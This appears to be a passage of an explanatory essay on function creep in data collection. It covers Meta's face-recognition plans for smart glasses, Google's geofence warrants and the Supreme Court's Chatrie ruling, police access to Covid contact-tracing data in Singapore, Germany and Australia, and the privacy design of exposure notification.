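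A bystander's legal position may be weaker too. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), an Illinois appeals court upheld the dismissal of a claim over Apple's face and fingerprint unlocking, because Apple did not collect or possess data that stayed on users' devices. Meta could make the same argument, although a court might treat a bystander differently because Apple's users had chosen to enroll themselves.

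European regulators are less likely to accept face recognition on the glasses. The EDPB, the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, warned in its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) that this combination poses a high risk to people's rights in public spaces. Soares notes in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage to Train* (2026) that the nonbinding statement also rejects any attempt by manufacturers to shift their legal duties onto wearers.

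### The recording light

Meta's main safeguard for bystanders is a small white light that blinks when the glasses take a photo or video. It helps only people who see it and know what it means. HateAid, a German organization that supports victims of online abuse, found that 61 percent of adults did not recognize the light as a recording signal and 65 percent could not confidently tell the glasses from ordinary ones.

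HateAid has an interest in such results because it is seeking a German sales ban on one Ray-Ban model, as its *Big Brother is watching* explains. But an American survey by Security.org points the same way. Only 20 percent of adults were very confident that they could recognize camera glasses, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Most Americans worry about being secretly recorded by smart wearables* (2026).

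Some owners physically disable the recording light to film in secret. In July 2026, Meta moved to make the light tamper-proof while also testing always-on "super-sensing" glasses, according to *Smart glasses privacy reckoning* (Constantin, 2026).

Kimery (2026) reports in *Meta’s smart glasses privacy defense falters when AI can use camera* that the glasses' AI can analyze the surroundings without turning on the indicator light. Making the light harder to tamper with would not change this. Even if the light came on every time, it would not show whether the wearer was filming someone or finding out their name.

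### What wearers and bystanders want

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, surveyed 232 current or potential wearers of smart glasses and 293 bystanders in China about six imagined situations that differed in setting and in whether the people knew each other. Bystanders said what information and protection they expected, and wearers said what they were willing to provide. Bystanders wanted more say before recording began, and more control over how recordings were shared, than wearers would give them. In sensitive settings, 65 to 90 percent of bystanders said they would take some defensive action. They may do less in real situations, especially if they don't notice the glasses.

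In a second study with 20 participants, the same researchers paired specialists in human-computer interaction with experienced users to assess twelve privacy technologies. All had drawbacks. Signals that were conspicuous enough to warn bystanders disrupted social situations, while devices and gestures for refusing consent made bystanders responsible for protecting themselves. Automatic protection, such as blurring faces, took control away from users. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving automatic protection for sensitive places and using simple signals in public ones.

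Many people seem to want to wear smart glasses but not to be recorded by them. In an August 2026 survey reported in Bitkom's *An Smart Glasses scheiden sich die Geister* (2026), 43 percent of Germans said they would wear smart glasses, but 76 percent did not want to be recorded by other people's. Bitkom is the German digital industry's trade association, so it has little reason to exaggerate the opposition.

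In the Security.org survey, published as *2026 Smart Glasses Market Report and Adoption Statistics* (2026), 80 percent of American women and 70 percent of men were worried about face recognition.

### Use by police and immigration officers

Police have used purpose-built face recognition glasses since at least 2018, when officers at a railway station in Zhengzhou, China, wore a model made by the Chinese company LLVision. State media credited the glasses with helping to catch seven wanted people.

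The documented use of Meta's glasses by American officers is much more limited. In 2025, 404 Media published photos of a Customs and Border Protection agent wearing a pair at an immigration raid in Los Angeles. The agency said it had no arrangement with Meta, and the photos do not show that the agent used the glasses to identify anyone. Immigration agents can already scan faces with Mobile Fortify on their phones. A version of NameTag limited to a wearer's acquaintances would add little to that ability, though an officer could run pictures from the glasses through another search system, as the I-XRAY students did.

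### The case for recognizing faces

*Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports on a July interview with Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer. Bosworth said that blind people's most common request is to know who is in the room with them. He said they want to know which of their acquaintances are present and are not asking for a global database. Veterans with traumatic brain injuries had asked for similar help remembering whom they were talking to and how they knew them. Facial recognition could also help people with prosopagnosia, or face blindness, who may fail to recognize even close friends. By common estimates, they make up around 2 percent of the population.

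Bosworth has a commercial interest in the glasses, and a month earlier Meta had refused to tell WIRED whether it was building NameTag for blind users. But people without a stake in Meta's glasses have similar hopes for wearable AI. *Black Mirror?* (Ma, Govers and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 5,053 social media comments about the Looki L1, a wearable camera that turns its owner's day into a searchable archive. Many commenters compared it to dystopian fiction, but a substantial number thought it could help people with dementia, memory loss or other disabilities.

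Sighted people recognize their acquaintances without asking permission, and a tool that does this for a blind person only removes a disadvantage. I have no good objection to that argument when the wearer already knows the person.

The argument that face recognition helps blind people does not extend to a version that identifies anyone with a public profile, since sighted people cannot learn a stranger's name by looking at them.

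Blind users don't need an app that keeps strangers' faces. OrCam's MyEye, a small camera that clips onto glasses, already announces the names of people its user has enrolled. With this design, the user can ask acquaintances for consent when enrolling them, and the software can discard every face that doesn't match.

Enrollment is harder for someone with memory loss, who may most need help recognizing a person they met once and forgot to add. A folder of unidentified faces would let the wearer name people afterwards, as Ring's Familiar Faces does with visitors. This may be why NameTag had one. Meta could offer the folder only to people with a medical need, but it would have to ask for proof of disability, which many users would resent.

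### Meta's position in late 2026

Bosworth confirmed in the July interview that Meta was still considering face recognition. By September the company had not announced NameTag as a product and still said it had made no final decision, according to virtual.reality.news.

A Meta patent filing published on August 13 describes a system that recognizes the people in view, cuts a clip whenever one of them does something, such as picking up an object, and assembles the clips into a highlight reel (Cox, 2026, *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People*). The filing's example is a dinner party, but the same software would produce a record of what each guest did. Companies patent many things they never build. Patent offices usually publish applications about 18 months after filing, so the idea probably predates the dispute over NameTag.

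Opposition to the glasses has grown even without face recognition. New York banned them from all 1,240 of its courts in July. In November, the Dutch data protection authority advised consumers to hold off on buying AI camera glasses for general use. A week later, Dutch groups asked an Amsterdam court to halt sales of Meta's glasses and to stop Meta from training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. Soares reports that a ruling is due by December 24.

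The training claim concerns another change of purpose, in which a video someone took as a memento is used to train AI models. The GDPR amendments backed by EU member states would explicitly recognize a company's legitimate interest as a legal basis for such training. They would also drop an unconditional right to object that the European Commission had proposed. With or without that right, a bystander who does not know she is in a video is unlikely to object.

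### What exposure before launch achieved

NameTag was easy for Meta to give up in June because it had not launched, so no customer had paid for it or come to rely on it. After the Super Bowl backlash, Ring dropped only its Flock integration, which had not launched either, and kept Familiar Faces. Facebook's photo system ran for almost 11 years before Meta shut it down. Because NameTag was exposed before launch, bystanders probably also avoided a problem that cities had with Flock, whose records could remain in other agencies' files after a city cancelled. As far as anyone outside Meta knows, NameTag had not collected any strangers' faces.

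Meta responded more to proof that the code existed than to news of the plan. After the February report, the letters to regulators and the appeal from 75 organizations, it left the components in the app and apparently gave the feature a friendlier name. It removed the components a day after WIRED showed that they were on people's phones.

But no court or regulator ordered the removal, and Meta has not promised to stay out of face recognition. It could restore the software in another app update, subject to biometric privacy laws where they exist.

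WIRED could find the code only because Meta had put it on users' phones, where outsiders can inspect it. If Meta had planned to match faces on its own servers, the app might have contained little evidence of the feature. Meta could also keep the next version off phones until launch.

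## Google Location History and geofence warrants

Meta removed NameTag before anyone could use it, but Google collected location records from hundreds of millions of people for years before moving the records onto users' own devices. The records came from Location History, a service that logged where a user's phone had been. In 2016 American police began requesting them with geofence warrants, which are court orders for a company to disclose which devices were in a given area during a given time. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the Fourth Amendment protects these records.

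### What users signed up for

Location History gave users a map of their past movements, called Timeline, where they could look up a restaurant they had visited two weeks earlier. Google used the same data to give commute tips, show how busy places were and sell advertising. Google could tell a store how many people had seen an ad and then visited, without naming any of them.

Much of what the public knows about the system comes from the robbery case against Okello Chatrie, in which Google staff testified. The trial judge found in *United States v. Chatrie* (Lauck, 2022) that Location History was off by default, but that Google might prompt a user several times to turn it on, for instance when they first opened Maps and again when they first opened Photos. The screen explained that the service "Saves where you go with your devices". Neither this screen nor the longer explanation that users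 could open mentioned the police. Once on, the service recorded constantly, even if the user deleted the app that had prompted them. In 2018 a Google employee apparently wrote in an email that the settings felt designed to make turning Location History off possible but too difficult for people to figure out.

About 592 million accounts, roughly a third of all Google users, had Location History on by October 2018, according to Criminal Legal News' *Beyond Geofence Warrants*.

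### How Google located a phone

Location History saved a position about every two minutes. The estimate could draw on several kinds of signal:

- GPS: the phone times signals from satellites to work out how far away each one is. This works best under open sky.
- Wi-Fi: the phone measures the signal strength of nearby networks, and software compares the result with a database of where those networks are. This also works indoors.
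- Cell towers: the phone's connection to a tower shows roughly which area it is in, but that area can cover several square miles.

Bluetooth beacons and internet addresses could also help locate a phone. Together the signals could place it within about 20 meters, and sometimes within three. Google could estimate the phone's elevation too, and therefore which floor of a building it was on.

### Asking who was there

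With a geofence warrant, police give a company a place and a time and ask who was there, whereas they often start with a suspect and ask for that person's records. Google kept Location History in a central database called Sensorvault, with each position linked to a user's account. To answer a geofence warrant, even one for the phones near a single bank, Google had to check the stored coordinates of every user, hundreds of millions of people, against the area the police had drawn.

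The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) cites Google's figures for geofence warrants. Google received its first in 2016, then received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Google also told the trial court that the number had risen by over 1,500 percent from 2017 to 2018, which implies that it received at most about 60 in 2017. By 2022, geofence warrants made up more than a quarter of all warrants Google received in the United States.

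Geofence warrants are a form of function creep in which a new party, the police, uses data collected for another purpose. No legislature debated whether Location History, a travel diary, should also help the police find suspects, and the product looked the same to its users throughout.

In 2018, after receiving early warrants that it considered too broad, Google worked out a three-step procedure with the Justice Department's computer crime section, under which it withheld names until the last step. But Lauck found that Google had no fixed limit on the area, duration or number of users. An employee reviewed each warrant and could refer doubtful ones to the company's lawyers.

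### The credit union robbery

On May 20, 2019, at about 4:50 p.m., a man with a gun robbed the Call Federal Credit Union in Midlothian, Virginia, and left on foot with $195,000. Security footage showed him holding what looked like a phone to his face. After two leads pointed to the wrong people, a detective applied for a geofence warrant on June 14. The magistrate signed it without asking him any questions.

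The warrant covered a circle with a radius of 150 meters, or about 17.5 acres, which took in the credit union and a neighboring church. Police and Google then narrowed the accounts in three steps:

1. Google searched for devices inside the circle between 4:20 and 5:20 p.m. and gave police a list of 19, without names. The list contained 210 location points, according to Midpage's *United States v. Chatrie*, a summary of the trial court's opinion.
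2. Police chose nine of the devices. Google supplied their movements from 3:50 to 5:50 p.m., including those outside the circle.
3. Police chose three of the nine, and Google identified the account holders. One was Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed toward a residential area right after it.

The evidence later included a matching gun, nearly $100,000 in cash in bands signed by the teller, and Chatrie's confession. He pleaded guilty but appealed over how police had found him.

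The other 18 people on the first list had only been near the credit union, or had seemed to be. Police at first asked for the additional movements and identities of all 19 people. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson noted that they cut the list to nine only because Google insisted. The other ten people's additional movements stayed private because of a company policy that the warrant did not require police to follow. For three of the nine devices, the records showed trips to and from places such as homes, a school and a hospital.

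Those 19 may not have been everyone nearby. Anyone who had left their phone at home or had never turned on Location History would have been missing from the list. If the robber had been one of these people, everyone Google identified would have been innocent.

### Why a phone inside the circle may have been outside it

Google stored each position as a point with a circle around it, and aimed to size the circle so that the phone had a 68 percent chance of being inside. When Google answered a geofence warrant, it counted a phone as present if the point fell within the area police had specified, regardless of the circle's size.

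One circle in the Chatrie data had a radius of about 387 meters, according to Midpage. It covered more than six times the area of the geofence. Suppose that Google had placed that phone's point exactly at the center of the geofence, and that its errors followed a bell curve of equal width in every direction. The chance that the phone was within a distance *r* of the point would then be:

1 − 0.32^((*r*/*R*)²)

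Here *R* is the radius of Google's 68 percent circle. With *r* = 150 and *R* = 387, the probability that the phone was inside the geofence is about 16 percent, yet Google would have reported it as inside.

Errors at the boundary remain even with greater precision. If a phone has a 20-meter circle and its estimated location is just inside the boundary, the odds that the phone is outside are still close to even. Google would also leave out a phone that was inside the boundary if its estimated location fell outside.

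The later steps can correct some of these mistakes, because a series of points along a road is better evidence than one uncertain point. This is why Chatrie's route before and after the robbery mattered. But to check the route of someone who merely drove past, police have to look at where else that person went.

### Moving the records to users' phones

In December 2023 Google announced that it would store Location History on users' devices instead of its servers, shorten the default storage period from 18 months to three, and encrypt backups so that it could not read them. The U.S. Supreme Court dates the move to on-device storage to July 2025.

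Google told the Court that it could no longer answer geofence warrants for Location History. To find out who was near a bank, Google had to search a single collection of everyone's movements. With on-device processing, each phone holds only its owner's records. Police can still get a warrant to search a particular phone, but they must first know whose phone they want.

Moving Location History data to the phone gives users control over records of their own movements. On-device processing would have protected privacy less in NameTag, because the wearer's phone would have stored strangers' faces.

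Google's change took a useful tool away from investigators. The Chatrie case suggests that a geofence warrant can find a robber after other leads have failed, though how often the method works is somewhat uncertain. The change also blocks narrow requests that a careful judge would approve.

### What the Supreme Court decided

The trial judge had found the warrant unconstitutional but let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had relied on the warrant in good faith. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighboring states, split 7 to 7 over whether the police had conducted a search. The Supreme Court agreed to decide whether the police had violated the Fourth Amendment, but not the good-faith question.

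In *Carpenter*, police had obtained seven days of phone company records showing which cell towers a robbery suspect's phone connected to. The Supreme Court held in 2018 that this was a search, which generally requires a warrant. It reasoned that people carry their phones almost everywhere and that the records let police reconstruct anyone's movements after the fact. It refused to apply the third-party doctrine because people can hardly avoid creating these records.

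On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Chatrie* that getting Location History data is a search too. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five of the six. She pointed out that Location History was more detailed than the records in *Carpenter*, with about 720 positions a day compared with 101. Users also treated it as a personal journal.

The government argued that two hours of data were too little to count. Kagan answered that even a short record can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic, and that police with access to the whole database can choose in hindsight which two hours they want.

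The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn Location History on. Kagan replied that Google had repeatedly prompted people to enable it, sometimes warning that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. Google had also not told them how often or how precisely it would record them, she wrote. She added that almost everything people do on a smartphone requires some kind of opt-in. Under the government's rule, people could therefore lose their constitutional protection by using a phone's ordinary features.

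Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that a search had occurred but relied on property law. Google's agreement described the data as the user's information and let users edit, export or delete it, so he concluded that it belonged to Chatrie just as a paper diary would.

The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid. It sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit to consider whether each of the warrant's three steps was supported by probable cause and specific enough. The Fourth Circuit can also reconsider whether the police acted in good faith. In emergencies, police may still be able to get location data without a warrant.

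### The dissent

Justice Samuel Alito argued in the main dissent that the Court should not have ruled, because Google had already made the procedure obsolete and the good-faith rule would almost certainly keep Chatrie's conviction in place. Justice Clarence Thomas joined only this part of the dissent. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) agrees that the decision will probably not help Chatrie, but considers it important for future police work.

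Alito also thought that no search had taken place, because Chatrie had voluntarily given Google his location in return for a service, much as a bank customer gives the bank a record of payments. Google had warned users in its terms that it might share location information with law enforcement. The police had asked for location data covering two hours around a credit union, which is a public place, whereas *Carpenter* had dealt with a week or more of a person's movements. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with him on these points, but not that the Court should have declined the case.

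Alito's argument about future cases is stronger than his argument about Chatrie's consent. Card payments, like location data, can show that someone visited a psychiatrist, and few people can live without a bank account, yet the Fourth Amendment does not require police to get a warrant for bank records. Alito asked whether police would now need one for Amazon purchases or Google searches. The majority gave reasons for protecting location data but no clear test for other records. On consent, however, a line about law enforcement in Google's terms would hardly tell an ordinary user that police could search everyone's movements by place.

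### The two restraints compared

Google announced its change in 2023, about seven years after the first geofence warrant, and had made it by July 2025, 11 months before the Supreme Court ruled. The ruling therefore came too late to affect police access to the database it was about. The trial judge had found the Chatrie warrant unconstitutional in 2022, so legal pressure may have contributed to Google's change.

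Google's change does more to protect its own users. It prevents searches by location even when police have a valid warrant, and it also prevents them by foreign governments and hackers who might have targeted the central database. But it applies to only one service at one company, and Google could reverse it.

The ruling covers phone location records held by any company, and neither Google nor a rival can undo it by changing a product. But it limits only government in the United States, which can still get the records with a warrant. Companies may still collect the data and use it for advertising. If Google moved Location History back to its servers, police could ask for it again, but they would need a warrant that the courts accept.

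### Warrants that the courts have yet to settle

It is still unclear whether police can write a valid geofence warrant. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2024), which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled in another robbery case that they cannot. It reasoned that a warrant to search every user's records is a general warrant, the kind of open-ended warrant the Fourth Amendment was written to forbid. It too let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

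Orin Kerr, a legal scholar who supported the government, told the Supreme Court in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026) that a warrant can be valid if it is sufficiently limited in time and space. He said the first step of the Chatrie warrant met this standard, but that the second step's constitutionality was unclear. Justice Jackson went further and wrote that the second and third steps were invalid because the police chose whose data to examine without going back to a magistrate. If the Fourth Circuit agrees with her, police could probably fix the problem by asking a magistrate to approve each selection.

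The Fourth Circuit is now considering that question. A former federal magistrate judge and a group of law professors have urged it to find the warrant too broad, according to Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants*. *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (Mealey's, 2026) reported on October 20 that the court had scheduled argument.

Other companies still store location data centrally. Apple, Lyft, Snapchat and Uber have all received geofence warrants, though Google is the only company known to have answered them. NC Criminal Law gives the example of Starbucks, whose privacy notice allows its apps to collect customers' precise location and sets no specific limit on how long the company may keep it. Police would now normally need a warrant to get those records.

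On-device storage is harder for phone companies to adopt, because a network has to know which tower a phone is using to connect a call. They could delete the records sooner but cannot avoid creating them. *Carpenter* left open whether police need a warrant for a list of every phone that connected to a particular tower. After *Chatrie*, such a request looks like a search too.

Police also use keyword warrants to ask Google who searched for a particular phrase, such as a victim's address. Because these warrants start from a search term instead of a place, moving location data to people's phones does not stop them. The Supreme Court did not rule on keyword warrants.

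### Buying location data

Government agencies can also buy location data without going to a judge. An app that collects a phone's location, such as a weather app, may send it to advertising companies along with an identifier for the phone. Brokers combine these records from many apps and sell access to them. The records usually don't include names, but a phone's location every night can reveal who owns it.

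Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, told the Senate in March 2023 that the bureau had bought location data in the past. Later that year, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that the department's immigration and border agencies and the Secret Service had broken department privacy rules when using purchased phone location data. The Pentagon has also shown interest in buying commercial data in bulk.

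It is unclear whether *Chatrie* applies when agencies buy location records from brokers. Kagan wrote that police intrude on a person's privacy when they "demand" location records, which describes an order to a company but not a sale. Elsewhere she wrote that the government conducts a search when it "accesses" them, which could cover both. Agencies can argue that the Fourth Amendment does not stop them from buying what any business can buy. The best reply is probably that people who let a weather app see their location have not agreed to share a record of their movements with the police, even if the police pay for it. Gorsuch's property reasoning might also support a challenge, if courts decide that a broker cannot give up another person's property rights in those records.

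Legislators could settle the matter without waiting for a court case. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have barred law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get, but the Senate did not pass it. In 2025 Montana passed a law restricting such purchases.

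## Covid contact tracing data and the police

During the Covid pandemic, many governments asked people to use apps that recorded whom they had been near or which places they had visited, so that health officials could warn those exposed to an infected person. The apps used little or no AI. They are relevant to function creep because several governments promised to use the data only for public health and protected that promise in different ways.

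Some contact tracing apps were proximity apps, which used Bluetooth to record which other phones had been nearby. Others were check-in apps, which recorded a visit when someone scanned a QR code at the door of a restaurant or shop. Check-in data is usually more useful to police because, like the results of a geofence warrant, it can show who was at a place at a given time.

### Singapore's broken assurance

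Singapore launched a proximity app, TraceTogether, in March 2020 and later gave out tokens that recorded contacts without a phone. Phones exchanged encrypted identifiers and deleted them after 25 days. The government held the key that linked each identifier to a person, so it could read a user's contacts once the user uploaded them.

In June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of the program, wrote on Facebook that only authorized contact tracers would use the data (Mothership, 2021). Several other ministers gave similar blanket assurances, according to an opposition speech published by the Workers' Party (2021).

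On January 4, 2021, a member of Parliament asked whether police could use TraceTogether data. Tan (2021) replied for the government in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used* that the Criminal Procedure Code let police obtain "any data" for criminal investigations, including TraceTogether's. Balakrishnan told Parliament the next day that he had not thought of the code when he gave his assurance. Ministers also disclosed that police had used the data once, in a murder investigation.

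Balakrishnan pointed out that the code also covers phone and bank records, and argued that police need tools to fight serious crime. Few people would want a murder to go unsolved because police couldn't use a record the government already held. But while phone and bank records exist because people make calls and payments, Singaporeans created TraceTogether records because their government asked them to and told them who would see the data.

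Four days after the parliamentary answer, the government acknowledged its error in *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021) and promised a law. Parliament passed it on February 2. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021) sets out the main provisions:

- Public agencies may use identifiable data from TraceTogether and SafeEntry, the national check-in system, only for contact tracing or for investigating and prosecuting seven categories of serious offense. These include terrorism, kidnapping, causing death, serious sexual assault and drug offenses that carry the death penalty.
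- The limits apply whatever any other law provides.
- An official who misuses the data can face two years in prison and a fine of S$20,000, four times the maximum fine under the general rules for public officers.
- Agencies must stop collecting the data once the pandemic is over and delete what they hold as soon as practicable.

The law narrowed police powers under the code but did not restore the original promise, and the Progress Singapore Party voted against it for that reason. *'Trust was broken', PSP opposes TraceTogether Bill* (Fan, 2021) reports that party member Leong Mun Wai urged the government to keep to its initial statement. The Workers' Party speech argued that the government could have avoided the furore by being clear about police powers from the start. That seems right, since an exception for murder and terrorism might well have won public support in March 2020, and people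 would have known about it when deciding whether to install the app.

It is hard to tell how much the disclosure hurt the program. The opposition politician Giam (2021) warned in *TraceTogether and police investigations* that fewer people might use the app. Nearly 80 percent of residents had the app or a token when the news broke, and the ministry put the figure at more than 80 percent on February 1. But the government had already announced that people would need one or the other to enter shops and workplaces, so these numbers are a poor measure of trust. Tiong later used the episode in *Speech by Kenneth Tiong on the Public Sector (Governance) (Amendment) Bill* to warn Parliament about another data-sharing law.

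In February 2023 the government said that it had deleted the identifiable data, except for records connected with the murder case.

### A simulated infection in Mainz

German police had used contact data before Luca, the country's best-known check-in app, was widely used. In the summer of 2020, restaurants kept paper lists of their guests, and the Bavarian police, among others, used them in unrelated investigations. An expert quoted in the Science Media Center's *Luca-App* recalled this and predicted that other authorities might want the app's data too.

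By then German law allowed contact data to be used only for tracing infections, under an amendment to the Infection Protection Act that the federal parliament had passed in November 2020. This rule was much stricter than the GDPR's general principle of purpose limitation, because it ruled out the argument that a new purpose was compatible with the old one.

As a technical safeguard, Luca also encrypted check-ins so that the health office and the venue had to cooperate to read them, and the company could not read them by itself.

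On the night of November 29, 2021, a man suffered a severe head injury outside a restaurant in Mainz and later died. To find witnesses, police asked the local health office, with prosecutors' approval, for the Luca data on guests who had been there at the time. According to *Germany's Covid tracing app data used illegally by police* (Murphy, 2022), the health office then simulated an infection at the restaurant. Encryption had kept the data from outsiders, but it provided no way to verify that anyone was really infected.

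The number of people affected is often misreported. In January 2022 the data protection commissioner for Rhineland-Palatinate put it at 21 in *Nach Erhebung und Nutzung von Kontaktdaten aus der LUCA-App durch die Staatsanwaltschaft* (2022), and news reports repeated that figure. The commissioner's later annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz 2022* (2023), says that the Luca file covered 48 people and that police separately copied 21 paper forms at the restaurant. The later figures are probably more accurate, because the commissioner had investigated in the meantime.

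The Local reported that prosecutors apologized after an outcry. According to DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022), politicians warned that the case would help protest groups that opposed all pandemic restrictions. The commissioner, Dieter Kugelmann, said that the authorities either had not known the law or had disregarded it. He found that they had unlawfully used the data for a new purpose, and he lodged a formal objection with the state justice ministry. He had no heavier penalty available because German data protection authorities generally cannot fine public bodies.

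In January, according to Kugelmann's office, those involved had conceded that the access was not allowed. But in March the Ministerium der Justiz Rheinland-Pfalz (2022) told the state parliament that the chief public prosecutor's office in Koblenz had reviewed the case and found the access lawful. The minister would give the office's reasons only in a closed session.

The same review covered several cases in which investigators had used paper contact lists, and for these the ministry did give the reasoning. Koblenz approved access in two investigations of attempted killings in Trier and one of suspected gang theft in Neuwied, because it thought the seriousness of the crimes outweighed the guests' interest in privacy. It rejected access in only one of the cases covered by the new law. In that case, a man was accused of sexually insulting a waitress, and police had identified him from the contact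 form he filled in at the bar. Prosecutors dropped the case because they considered the information unusable.

Kugelmann has the better argument. The Infection Protection Act contained no exception for serious crime, and Germany's code of criminal procedure bars investigators from taking steps that conflict with a special rule of this kind. By weighing the crime against the guests' privacy, the prosecutors were in effect adding the exception that Singapore's parliament had written into law. The minister said that the decision was up to the courts and that the federal parliament could change the act. He saw no need for further action, because in February 2022 the state had stopped requiring restaurants to collect contact data, and it had also cancelled its Luca contract.

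The commissioner agreed that similar incidents were unlikely once collection had stopped. He had also received a few reports that businesses might be using old contact data for advertising, and told the businesses to delete it. Luca's maker later turned the app into a payment service for restaurants.

### Australia's two systems

Australia's national government launched COVIDSafe, a proximity app, in late April 2020. Unlike Singapore, it addressed police access before there were any contact lists to request. The health minister issued an order restricting the data to contact tracing, under a power that overrode all other Australian law. Parliament replaced the order with a statute that took effect on May 16.

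The statute made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to collect, use or disclose the app's data for an unauthorized purpose. Police could use the data only to investigate breaches of the rules protecting it. *When Trust Fails Purpose* (Morris and Bunn, 2023) notes that one of the statute's stated aims was to encourage people to accept and use the app.

Western Australia made a similar promise about its own check-in app, SafeWA, but did not pass a law to protect the data. The state launched SafeWA on November 25, 2020. Its premier, Mark McGowan, wrote on Facebook that only authorized health department contact tracers would be able to see the data. On December 5 the state made it compulsory for people to give their contact details at certain venues, either through an app or on paper. Christopher Dawson, who was both police commissioner and state emergency coordinator, issued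 that order in his role as coordinator.

On December 12 a sniper killed Nick Martin, a former leader of the Rebels motorcycle gang, at the Perth Motorplex racetrack. Police obtained an order for SafeWA data two days later, and on December 23 they received records of 1,639 check-ins at the track. They apparently wanted the data mainly to find witnesses. They used a law that lets police demand business records, and Morris and Bunn question whether a health department's check-in records count as business records. No court had to decide the question because the killer pleaded guilty.

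ZDNet's *Auditor finds WA Police accessed SafeWA data 3 times* reports that Western Australia's auditor general found police had sought SafeWA data seven times by the end of May 2021. One request concerned an assault that left someone with a cut lip. The health department supplied data three times, covering more than 2,400 people. Police were using a legal power, under orders issued by justices of the peace. The app's privacy policy mentioned disclosures required by law, but the public assurances had left them out.

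The state government learned of this well before the public did. In March 2021 the head of the health department wrote to the police commissioner, warning that public confidence was at risk. Police made three applications for data after that letter, and the department did not hand over data for any of them. McGowan asked the police to stop using the data, but they refused. iTnews' *WA Police refused request to stop accessing Covid check-in app data* quotes him as saying the commissioner told him that police may lawfully access any information "unless it is expressly unlawful".

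McGowan's government therefore made police access to check-in data unlawful. It introduced a bill on June 15, 2021, the day the public learned of the access, and Parliament passed it two days later. The Western Australian Government's *Protection of Information* (2021) act limits the use of check-in data to contact tracing and closely related purposes. It overrides the law police had relied on, sets a maximum penalty of three years in prison for violations, and requires most records to be destroyed after 28 days.

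The act has gaps, however. It let police keep using data they had already obtained through court-style orders, either in the original investigation or for a related purpose. It also appears not to cover the G2G Pass, a police-managed permit for traveling into the state. Police had used data from the pass in more than a dozen investigations, including drug cases.

The Mandarin's *Who's been looking at your check-in data?* describes similar disputes in two other Australian states. Queensland police used check-in data while investigating people reported to be acting suspiciously, then told officers not to seek it again except in extraordinary circumstances. In Victoria, a minister defended the police's right to ask for the data.

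The Mandarin also reports that SafeWA use did not change in the week after the news broke. Health Support Services' *SafeWA turns one* (2021) reports that by November 2021, about 2 million people had registered and checked in more than 463 million times. Check-ins were compulsory, so continued use is weak evidence that people still trusted the system. But police had issued no fines by mid-June and were not actively enforcing the rule, so people angry about the news could probably have stopped checking in without being punished.

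### What the Australian governments deleted

COVIDSafe's shutdown is unusually well documented because the statute required it to be. The health minister declared the app unnecessary on August 16, 2022, according to the privacy regulator's last report, OAIC's *COVIDSafe report May–November 2022*. That declaration triggered a duty to stop collecting data and delete what the government held. The regulator's *COVIDSafe assessment 5 obligations after the end of the COVIDSafe data period* found that the administrator had met most of its obligations. The regulator also confirmed that the national data store was empty, according to Government News' *COVIDSafe privacy reporting ends with a whimper*.

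Intelligence agencies picked up some COVIDSafe data while lawfully collecting other material, which the statute allowed. Their watchdog found no evidence that any agency deliberately targeted, decrypted or used the data in the six months covered by OAIC's *COVIDSafe report November 2021–May 2022*.

Western Australia's record is less clear. SafeWA's supplier had a process for deleting check-ins after 28 days, but the health department could copy those linked to an infected person or a close contact into its wider tracing system, where it might keep them indefinitely. A second audit in 2022 criticized the department for telling the public little about what that system held, according to iTnews' *WA Health criticised over Covid-19 data management*. The 2021 act lets the department keep records as long as it needs them for contact tracing and sets no final date.

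### How Apple and Google avoided a central list

Apple and Google took a different approach. In May 2020 they released exposure notification, a system built into iPhones and Android phones that health authorities could use in their own proximity apps. It works like this:

1. Each phone generates a new random key every day. From that key it computes a series of short codes called rotating identifiers. It broadcasts one over Bluetooth and replaces it every 10 to 20 minutes, so nobody can follow the phone by listening for a constant signal.
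2. Phones nearby store the codes they receive, along with the time and the signal strength, for about two weeks.
3. A user who tests positive gets a verification code from the health authority and can choose to upload the phone's recent daily keys to a server. The upload does not include the codes the phone received from other people.
4. All the other phones regularly download the keys of infected users. Each phone recomputes the codes those keys would have produced and compares them with the ones it has stored.
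5. If some match, the phone estimates from the signal strength and duration how risky the contact was. If the risk is above a threshold set by the health authority, the phone alerts its owner.

The comparison in step 4 happens entirely on the phone. The server has random keys from people who tested positive, but no record of whom they met or where. Police who demanded its contents would get a list of meaningless numbers. If they seized someone's phone, they would find codes from other phones but could not tell whose they were without getting those phones too. Google later removed its central store of users' movements in much the same way, by moving Location History to their devices.

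9to5Mac's *Contact tracing app data misused by police* (2022) pointed out that the Mainz police could not have misused exposure notification as they did Luca. Germany's official Corona-Warn-App used exposure notification and had been downloaded tens of millions of times, but police who wanted witnesses went to Luca, which had names and phone numbers.

The design had flaws in practice. In 2021 the privacy testing firm AppCensus found that Android phones were writing the codes to a system log that some preinstalled apps could read. The logging could have exposed people to phone makers and app companies, though it did not create a central list for police. Google said it was fixing the problem.

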